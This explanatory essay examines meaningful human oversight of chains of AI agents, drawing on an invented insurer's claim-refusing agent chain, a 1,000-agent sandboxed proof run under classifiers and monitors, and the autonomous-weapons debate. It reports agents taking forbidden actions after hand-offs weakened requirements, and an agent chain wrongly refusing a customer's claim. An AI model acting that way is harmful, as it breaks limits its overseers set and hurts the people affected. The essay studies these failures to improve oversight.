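# Meaningful human oversight of decisions made by chains of AI agents

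## Chains of AI agents and the ways people supervise them

Human oversight of AI agents is the work of directing, checking, stopping and correcting software that acts on someone's behalf. Agents have begun to pass work to other agents, so a decision that affects a person, such as refusing an insurance claim, may now result from dozens of small steps that no human took. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together and who encountered an earlier form of it in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants.

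### Agents, orchestrators and hand-offs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps and using tools. At its centre is a model, usually trained on large amounts of text, which on its own can only produce answers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists what else the model needs before it can act. A harness, which is ordinary software, provides instructions, memory and tools, stores passwords, and carries out the actions the model selects. These actions change an environment, such as a folder of files or a payment system. A person or institution sets the goal and grants the authority to act. The agent works in a loop: the model picks an action, the harness carries it out, the result comes back, and the model picks the next action. The strength of the model is a poor guide to what an agent can do to people, because a weak model may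 hold broad credentials while a capable one may have no authority to act.

A chain is a sequence or network of agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input or instruction. A hand-off is the point at which one agent passes a task, a result or authority to another. Many chains have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Programmers already use orchestrators. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates to several teammates, which research, debug and build at the same time.

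In an invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 home-insurance claims a day and processes them with an orchestrator and five sub-agents. A customer claims 6,000 euros for water damage from a pipe under her kitchen floor and uploads photographs, an invoice and a plumber's report. The orchestrator sends these documents to the first sub-agent to summarize. The plumber wrote that the pipe "had probably been dripping for a while", but the sub-agent summarizes this as a "long-standing leak". The orchestrator passes the summary, without the report, to a second sub-agent, which compares it with the policy, finds an exclusion for gradual damage and returns "not covered". A third sub-agent estimates the repair at 5,400 euros, and a fourth checks for signs of fraud and finds none. The orchestrator combines the results and decides to refuse the claim. It instructs the fifth sub-agent, which has access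 to the payment system and outgoing mail, to close the claim and send the customer a letter, which goes out eleven minutes after she submitted the form.

That one request involved ten hand-offs, five down the chain and five back, and about forty separate actions. The insurer is the principal, the organisation on whose behalf the chain acts. Its claims manager is the supervisor, the person assigned to oversee the chain, and she sees only one line about the case on her screen, "refused, gradual damage". The customer is neither principal nor supervisor. Zhu and Cai separate the same roles, reasoning that people can bear the consequences of an agent's work without having delegated or operated anything, and so need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

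### One lead agent and 999 helpers

Chains can be much larger than the insurer's. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines of working code without active human intervention. (Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Carlini works at Anthropic.) In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote over 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents did it again two months later in 28.7 hours.

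The researchers did nearly all of their work before the agents started. They chose the goal and broke the route to it into 60 statements (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), each with a one-line description. They added a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the September work. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. They told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead when a task was unclear. The agents got no further guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves.

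The researchers also gave each agent its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. The agents could reach each other only through a shared code repository and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The researchers chose this design because of failures in earlier runs, when the agents shared a single machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. They had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs.

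No researcher steered the agents during the 28.7-hour run. The harness sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a grader checked each proof the agents submitted. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions outside the live run.

The researchers then compared the new proof with September's. It was one-seventh as long and took one-third as many output tokens, the word fragments in which such models write. The comparison somewhat favours the larger team, which started from results the smaller team had already proved. Nobody had to read the proof to know that its steps were valid, because Lean had checked them. Lean does not check whether the theorem is the intended one, so in September people wrote the one-line statement of the goal themselves, and a separate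 program compared it with the standard version, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads his own effort to formalise the theorem, then reviewed the result.

People also gave the September run a little direction while it was going. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally sent instructions about priorities, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. By November, no one was sending even these instructions.

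Martin calls the November run a toy experiment, and its conditions were unusually well suited to work without a supervisor present. The work divides easily into separate parts, a computer can check whether an answer is right, and a mistake inside a sandbox harms nobody. The insurer has none of these advantages. No program can certify that a refusal is correct, and the letter goes to a real customer.

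### What a supervisor does

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, which means controlling an automated process by planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, without operating it directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explain the term by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. A person supervising AI agents works with them in almost the same way.

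The five functions come from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 1984 report uses "instructing" for the second function, which Sheridan elsewhere calls "teaching".

| Function | At the insurer | In the 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide which claims the chain may settle and what a good decision looks like | Choose the theorem and the 59 milestones |
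| Teach | Write the orchestrator's instructions, load the policy wording, set payment limits | Write the prompt, assign the roles, supply the 47 earlier results |
| Monitor | Watch refusals, payments and complaints as they come in | Leave the watching to a classifier and an offline monitor |
| Intervene | Hold a letter, halt a sub-agent, take over a claim | No steering by a researcher |
| Learn | Trace a batch of wrong refusals to the instruction behind them and rewrite it | Give every agent its own machine after the shared one failed |

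A version of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing is a large step in a chain, because the claims manager may notice that refusals have doubled and still not know which of six agents to stop.

The functions also run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, a supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, returns from intervening to instructing at longer ones, and applies lessons from experience to the next plan at the longest. Agents have taken over the fast part of this cycle first. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people set the strategy and Claude executes the work, which leaves planning, teaching and learning to people. But a supervisor who gives up monitoring and intervening can't catch a wrong letter before it goes out,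 and finds out about a bad instruction from its results.

### In, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe a person's position relative to the loop, an agent's cycle of action and result. A person is in the loop when the system cannot proceed without them. At the insurer, this would be a claims officer who has to approve every refusal before the letter is sent. This step is a gate, a point where the chain waits for approval from a person or an automated check. A person is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can stop it. For example, refusal letters might wait in a visible queue for an hour, and each is then sent unless the officer pulls it. A person over the loop does not follow each case. They set the limits within which the chain works, look at totals and samples, and change the rules when something is wrong. Some writers use "over the loop" to mean what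 "on the loop" means here. As defined here, the researchers in the November run were over the loop, and the gate before every command was a piece of software.

All three phrases suggest a single loop. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar criticism of the usual scales of machine autonomy, which picture one cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the person either inside or outside it. A chain has a loop for each agent and another for the orchestrator. The officer who approves the insurer's letters is in the fifth sub-agent's loop but not in the first's, where "dripping for a while" became "long-standing leak". By the time the case reaches her, the refusal looks routine.

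Even a person at the right step may make no difference. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which the human's job is to tick a box, because nobody designed the system to allow for a different judgment. Such oversight is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but does not change outcomes. They accept that a person in the loop can exercise effective control if the designers planned for it and can give a substantive argument that the arrangement works. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of control. Participants in the debate over autonomous weapons use the term "meaningful human control" for effective control.

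### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood's main distinction uses timing to divide supervision into control and oversight. Control is operational. It takes place before or during the system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. Examples of control include a payment limit in the harness and an officer's approval at a gate. Oversight includes appeals to a human reviewer and registers of near misses.

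Oversight and control depend on each other. Manheim and Homewood count an alarm that alerts someone to an odd pattern as oversight, but it prevents nothing unless that person has some control, such as a way to halt the letters. The boundary between oversight and control also depends on how one defines the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is a human in the loop and part of the system's control if they are treated as one system. The insurer's claims officer can be described in the same two ways. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of description to management, provided the company states clearly what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

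Legislators and companies often use "human oversight" to mean both control and review after the fact, and the phrase has that broad meaning below. "Control" means only the oversight that happens while the outcome can still change, as Manheim and Homewood define it. "Review after the fact" means looking back at finished work.

### Distance from the act and the price of review

Each hand-off between agents adds another interpretation between a person's instruction and what is done on their behalf. The claims manager wrote an instruction about gradual damage, but the agents worked out which leaks count as gradual, and on what evidence, in an exchange she never saw. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor of a complex, partly self-running system cannot be aware of everything in it at once. They observed that activity at other levels of a hierarchy is hard to see from any one level, which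 is efficient in normal conditions but makes it very difficult to work out the state of the system in abnormal ones. They also conjectured that loss of control becomes more likely as the levels multiply and each supervisor's span widens, unless subordinates interpret broad commands sensibly on the spot. Agents do interpret broad commands on the spot, which makes a chain useful but also means that they can decide to refuse a claim without any person seeing how they reached that decision.

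Having a person check each step can take as long as doing the work by hand. Suppose a reviewer at the insurer needs 30 seconds for each of the forty actions in a claim, or 20 minutes in total. If an experienced claims handler can settle the whole claim by hand in 20 minutes, the insurer pays for the agents and saves no labour, since 1,000 claims a day take about 333 hours of human work either way. For the Fermat run, checking each step would be impractical. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours make up to 28,700 agent-hours, and one person following them in real time, 40 hours a week without holidays, could need almost 14 years.

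Those figures leave out the limits of human attention, which make the problem worse. Manheim and Homewood concede that limits set in advance can be harder to guarantee than human review and approval of each output, but say these limits may still be the only workable choice where the system is too fast or human involvement costs too much. An insurer that wants its chain to save most of its claims handlers' time therefore has to let most of the forty actions in a claim go ahead without a human check.

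## The standard set in the debate over autonomous weapons

If most of a chain's actions go ahead without a human check, the people still involved need a standard for what their oversight must achieve. For more than a decade, diplomats, lawyers and military officers have debated such a standard for weapons that select their own targets. Two formulas dominate the debate. Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control" over attacks. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise well before a weapon fires.

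### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The month before, a minister had told Parliament that British weapons would always operate under human control. The group replied that the assurance meant little until the government explained what kind of control it had in mind, and asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

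That November the group sent delegates in Geneva a memorandum on what such control involves. Under the memorandum, the people who plan and launch an attack need to know what is in the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A human operator has to start the attack with a positive action, and those who weighed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the result. The information requirement is harder to meet than the requirement for a positive action, since pressing any button satisfies the latter.

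In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy, divided meaningful human control into three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's makers have designed and tested it, and the operators have trained on it, so that their control is effective. The third component puts much of the burden on people who are far from the weapon when it fires. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a definition so strict that soldiers have rarely met it. Bomber crews in the Second World War could not steer a bomb after releasing it and often missed by a wide margin, but few people would say that the bombing was outside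 human control.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 started from two extreme cases. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. Most would also say that a person isn't in control if she presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation. To rule out both cases, Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

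Roff and Moyes then spread these requirements over three layers. Before use, designers, buyers and trainers settle what the weapon can do and who may operate it. During use, the people who plan and carry out an attack judge its particular context and can still step in. After use, investigators and courts hold people responsible, which gives everyone earlier in the process a reason to take care. Roff and Moyes did not accept good design as a substitute for judgment about each attack. They worried that armed forces would stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one approval covered many targets over a wide area and a long time. An insurer could do much the same by asking its claims officer to approve refusals in batches of 200.

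### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American formula is a few months older. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept these words when it reissued the directive in January 2023. This rule applies to designers. Under another rule, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, according to the department's announcement of the 2023 version.

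US officials explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks why they preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, because he approves each recommended strike by reflex. A commander who understands an automated weapon and decides where, when and why to use it may exercise a great deal of judgment without touching the controls. The officials called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Roff and Moyes preferred "meaningful" partly because it is a general principle that does not shift with the context.

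Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, a captain might switch on her ship's automatic missile defences for two hours while crossing a strait. She judges the threat, the traffic in the area and the system's behaviour beforehand, and might then make no decision about any individual missile. The directive supports this advance judgment with conditions on the weapon. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for further input. Testers must test it under realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts. Its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. Senior officials review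 covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in spring 2026. By July a US Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress already requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report waivers.

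The formulas look more alike when they are applied to the insurer whose chain refused the water-damage claim.

| Formula | What it would require at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | The officer knows why the chain proposes this refusal, releases the letter by a deliberate act and answers for it |
| Horowitz and Scharre | The officer decides consciously and has the evidence to tell whether the refusal is lawful; the insurer has tested the chain and trained her |
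| Roff and Moyes | The insurer limits the chain in advance, the officer can step in before the letter goes out, and someone answers to the customer afterwards |
| Directive 3000.09 | The claims manager understands the chain, decides which claims it may handle and for how long, and can rely on it to stop or ask outside those limits |

Both sides reject unthinking approval, but they differ on whether a person must consider each case. Article 36's formula requires a person to look at the customer's claim, while the directive's approach could allow the manager to authorise a whole class of refusals in advance, provided the testing and the limits justify her confidence.

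### The wording in Geneva

Governments have tried to agree on common language under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reports in *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) that the group's members were still debating in September 2025 what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The phrase combines American terms with those of the campaigners.

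The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), explains the phrase through practical measures. States should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to disable itself.

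An insurer could copy most of this list. It could cap the number of claims refused per hour, bar the agents from rewriting their own instructions, and give the claims manager a way to halt outgoing mail.

Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft contained the requirement, with four specific measures. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep that level of detail. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The reason for this rule is that a bus carrying soldiers may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object.

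The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch explained that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people are to exercise them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

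States agreed on the wording without agreeing on what it required. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. This position is close to the American idea of judgment in advance.

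At the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, Jurist reported. The mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because some governments would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

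The American delegation favoured voluntary norms. Russia's delegate gave fuller reasons at the September meeting, saying that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that such weapons could even reduce harm. He called human control an important element of compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. So a government can endorse human control and still reject any outside check on whether its own arrangements provide it. A company that runs AI agents can take the same position towards a regulator.

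### Control spread over a process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch scholar of military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces don't work the way many in the debate assume, with one operator and one trigger. NATO's targeting cycle has six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and vet targets, and specialists match weapons to those targets. A commander then decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Lawyers and intelligence officers take part along the way.

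Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a target chosen in advance. He may never see the target with his own eyes. Other people have worked out the coordinates, estimated the danger to civilians and then selected the weapon, and the aircraft's computer helps determine when to release it. People exercise a good deal of control over the strike, but most of it hours or days before take-off, so someone who looked only at the cockpit would see little of it. Ekelhof argues that human control in military operations is distributed, and that the useful question is who decides what in each phase and how a new technology changes that.

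This is the closest precedent for a chain of AI agents. The insurer's chain also sets objectives, develops a case, reaches a decision, executes it and, if a complaint arrives, assesses the result. Ekelhof's argument explains why a single approval at the end is weak oversight, since the officer who approves the letters is in the pilot's position.

People staffed the phases that Ekelhof describes, and an analyst who doubted the evidence could tell a colleague. At the insurer, by contrast, agents fill the middle of the process and people remain only at the two ends. Distributed control can shrink in this way even if the organisation chart stays the same. A company that cites Ekelhof to justify its arrangements would have to name a person in some phase who could have altered the outcome.

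Weapons are also becoming more like agent chains. The definition in the adopted Geneva report covers any set of weapons and technical parts that work together and can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without the operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari applies this definition to a network of sensors, deciders and weapons. One node may detect a candidate target, another validate it and a third strike, and the nodes may swap roles as circumstances change. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon system. An orchestrator that picks its sub-agents afresh for each task poses the same difficulty for anyone who has to decide what to test and approve.

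In den Bosch recorded another understanding that applies well to chains of AI agents. It distinguishes between personnel determining a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel giving a system a category and letting it decide which objects belong. In the second case, the system still counts as autonomous. Similarly, a claims manager who lists forty claims for refusal has decided each one. If the manager gives the agents only an instruction about gradual damage, the agents decide which claims fall into that category.

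### Two test cases

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by computer. It can fire on an operator's command or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they had to cover many models from around the world. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had taught them to react quickly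 and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

A person decided to fire, so the attack meets the requirement of a positive action. It fails the rest of Horowitz and Scharre's list because the crew made a conscious decision based on a wrong classification, lacked the information to correct it, and had criteria and training that did not suit the conditions.

The second loss, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 and its pilot. In Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), radars showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered launchers to be made ready as a preparation, without ordering them to fire. One battery was in automatic mode, so readying its launchers removed the last obstacle to an attack, and it fired. Hand-offs between AI agents can fail in the same way, when an instruction meant only as preparation triggers an action.

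In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged enemy missiles only nine times, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. Under the American formula, commanders had exercised judgment when they deployed the batteries in automatic mode. That judgment was only as good as the testing behind it, and Directive 3000.09 now requires realistic testing.

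In the Gaza case, people had to approve far more decisions. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. According to the officers, the army allowed sweeping use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent accuracy. The main check on each target was whether it was a man. One officer said he served as a stamp of approval and spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike.

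The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts conflict over what the system was. Their descriptions of the human check could both be true, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules require. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would settle the matter.

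If the officers' account is right, the human review fails every version of meaningful human control. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10 percent would put some 3,700 people on the list wrongly. Checking each target's sex would remove the women among them but leave every misidentified man, because the reviewer was not looking for the kind of error the system made. The problem goes beyond automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, because even an alert and sceptical officer could not have judged whether a man belonged to an armed group in the time and with the evidence described.

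Ekelhof's approach draws attention to the people further up who accepted the sample as good enough, chose the threshold for marking a person and set the limits on civilian deaths. These human decisions had large effects and might count as judgment under the American formula. Whether the level of judgment was appropriate depends on how a commander could justify a known error rate when each error might kill a man and his family. The pressure for speed remains. Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that people may be unable to authenticate AI targeting quickly enough, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

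### Whether the terms are too vague

A common complaint about both formulas is that nobody can apply them. Human Rights Watch (2023) raised it against the American one, writing that the reissued directive missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from 2012. New wordings also keep appearing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" beside the better-known phrase, and The Cove, an Australian Army publication, finds three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

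This criticism of the terms as law is largely right. Agreeing on the wording in Geneva did not settle the dispute between states. Türkiye could join the consensus because it read "control and human judgment" as adding nothing to existing obligations, while other states saw the same text as the foundation for a treaty.

The complaint is weaker when the terms are used to guide design. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations without a formula, because people can recognise clear failures and reason from them. The cases of the Tornado crew and the officer with 20 seconds are clear failures, and an engineer could describe both in measurable terms: the time available, the evidence on the screen, the errors a reviewer could have detected, and the limits on what the machine could do alone. The December 2025 draft in Geneva sets limits of this kind on duration, area and number of engagements.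 Philosophers have gone further and proposed two general conditions, tracking, which requires a system to respond to human reasons, and tracing, which requires its outcomes to lead back to a responsible person.

Both formulas are vague about intermediate cases. The insurer cannot determine from either one whether four minutes per refusal is enough, or whether an officer must see the plumber's report or only a summary. Answering these questions would require measuring how well people detect errors under those conditions.

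### Where the analogy with civilian agents fails

The law of war permits soldiers to kill, and to accept some civilian deaths if these are not excessive relative to the military advantage. Human judgment in targeting exists largely to apply those rules, which have no counterpart in insurance. The insurer owes the customer a correct decision under her contract, and it cannot justify a wrongful refusal by the success of the whole operation. She can also ask for reasons and appeal, which the target of a strike cannot do.

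The stakes differ too. No one can reverse a death, but the insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim a month later with an apology and interest. Oversight can therefore rely more on review after the fact in civilian chains than in war, but only for decisions that can be reversed. A family that could not afford to repair its kitchen floor may have moved out by the time the insurer pays, and some agents delete records, release confidential data or deny urgent medical treatment.

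The number of decisions, however, makes human control harder for the insurer than for the Patriot commander. The Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in a month, and a commander could in principle study each engagement. The insurer's chain handles about 30,000 claims in a month and takes about 1.2 million actions. Applying Article 36's demand for human control over each individual attack to every action would make the chain unworkable. Applying it only to refusals might be feasible, depending on how many claims the chain refuses and how long a proper review takes.

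Civilian organisations have advantages that armies lack. Most of their customers are not trying to deceive the system. They can keep full records and reopen a sample of old cases to measure how often the chain was wrong, whereas an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. They also usually have more time. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute, while an insurer can hold a refusal letter until the next morning with almost no downside.

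## Turning that standard into conditions a chain can be checked against

Holding a refusal letter overnight helps only if the person reviewing it in the morning knows what to check. The phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide that check. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that an engineer or auditor can test.

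Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that theory, the process behind a person's decision has to respond to reasons, so someone under the influence of a potent drug isn't responsible. The process also has to be the person's own, which it isn't if they have been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both demands to people and machine together. They call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and regard both as necessary.

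### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. A system tracks a human reason if a change in that reason would change what the system does. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which I know that a player has won a match only if I would not believe it if he had lost, so a lucky guess is not knowledge.

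Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the test twice:

- If a morally relevant fact about the world were different, the system would register the difference and act accordingly.
- If the relevant people's reasons were different, the system would change its behaviour to match.

A chain can have a good record and still fail the standard. In one example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An insurer's chain might likewise reach the right answer on last year's claims because it responds to the word "old" in plumbers' reports. To find out, someone has to change one fact in a claim and run it again.

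No system passes for every possible change, so the two philosophers require only a level of reliability that depends on the setting. They would require more reliability from a care robot responding to a patient's distress than from a robot in a shop.

### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

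The condition is not met if one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The insurer could easily end up in the same position. Its engineer knows that the first sub-agent drops words like "probably" from its summaries, but considers refusals the claims department's responsibility. The claims manager answers for refusals, but believes that the agents read the plumber's report.

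The person who satisfies the tracing condition may have acted long before the outcome. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if he was too drunk to drive properly, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that operators must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. Before she lets the chain run, the claims manager should therefore find out whether she could stop a wrong refusal.

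### Proximal and distal reasons

A person usually has several reasons for one act, and a system can respond to some of them and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort these reasons by their distance from the act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies their work to AI agents. Proximal reasons are narrow and close in time, such as the intention to brake now or to send this draft. Distal reasons are broader and further away, and include plans, values, norms and the commitments that come with a job. A self-driving car may slow, merge and yield as it should and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

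Baum and colleagues imagine a software secretary that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting has a good explanation on its own, for instance that the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. Over a week, though, the secretary mostly declines students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader takes mentoring seriously and would reject this pattern. If she had reviewed the refusals one by one, she would probably have approved each one, because the pattern is visible only when they are viewed together.

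### An obedient sub-agent

In a chain, a distal reason may never reach the agent whose work depends on it. Suppose the claims manager had given the orchestrator this instruction: "Refuse gradual damage, because we don't pay when customers notice a leak and let it run. If the customer couldn't have seen the leak, send the claim to an officer." The first sub-agent summarizes the plumber's report as a "long-standing leak" and omits the pipe's location. The orchestrator then asks the second sub-agent only to compare the summary with the policy and report whether an exclusion applies.

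The second sub-agent finds the exclusion for gradual damage and answers "not covered". It has followed its instruction, and it would have answered "covered" if the summary had read "burst pipe". But the pipe ran under the kitchen floor, where the customer couldn't have seen it, and the claim should have gone to an officer. The orchestrator can't correct the mistake when the answer comes back, because it has no information about the floor.

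Two runs of the tracking test show the problem. If the pipe is moved to the open wall below the sink, the chain still refuses the claim, so the outcome does not depend on the fact that mattered to the manager. If the pipe is put back and her instruction is changed to "pay for all hidden leaks", the chain refuses again. Although every agent did its own task acceptably, the chain as a whole tracks neither that fact nor her purpose.

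Experiments suggest that such losses are easy to produce. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write instructions for sub-agents, found prompts that looked clean but lacked the background a role needed. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied requirements an agent must meet before it acts. In one task, a reviewer notes that nobody has given security approval for sharing a document. A model then writes a hand-off, and another agent chooses an action based on it without seeing the full policy.

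When the hand-off carried the requirement in full, no agent took a forbidden action. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2 percent of hand-offs had weakened or lost the requirement, and agents took a forbidden action in 31.9 percent of cases. When the hand-off left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7 percent had weakened or lost the requirement, and agents took a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of cases. The hand-off often still mentioned the approval, but as a formality.

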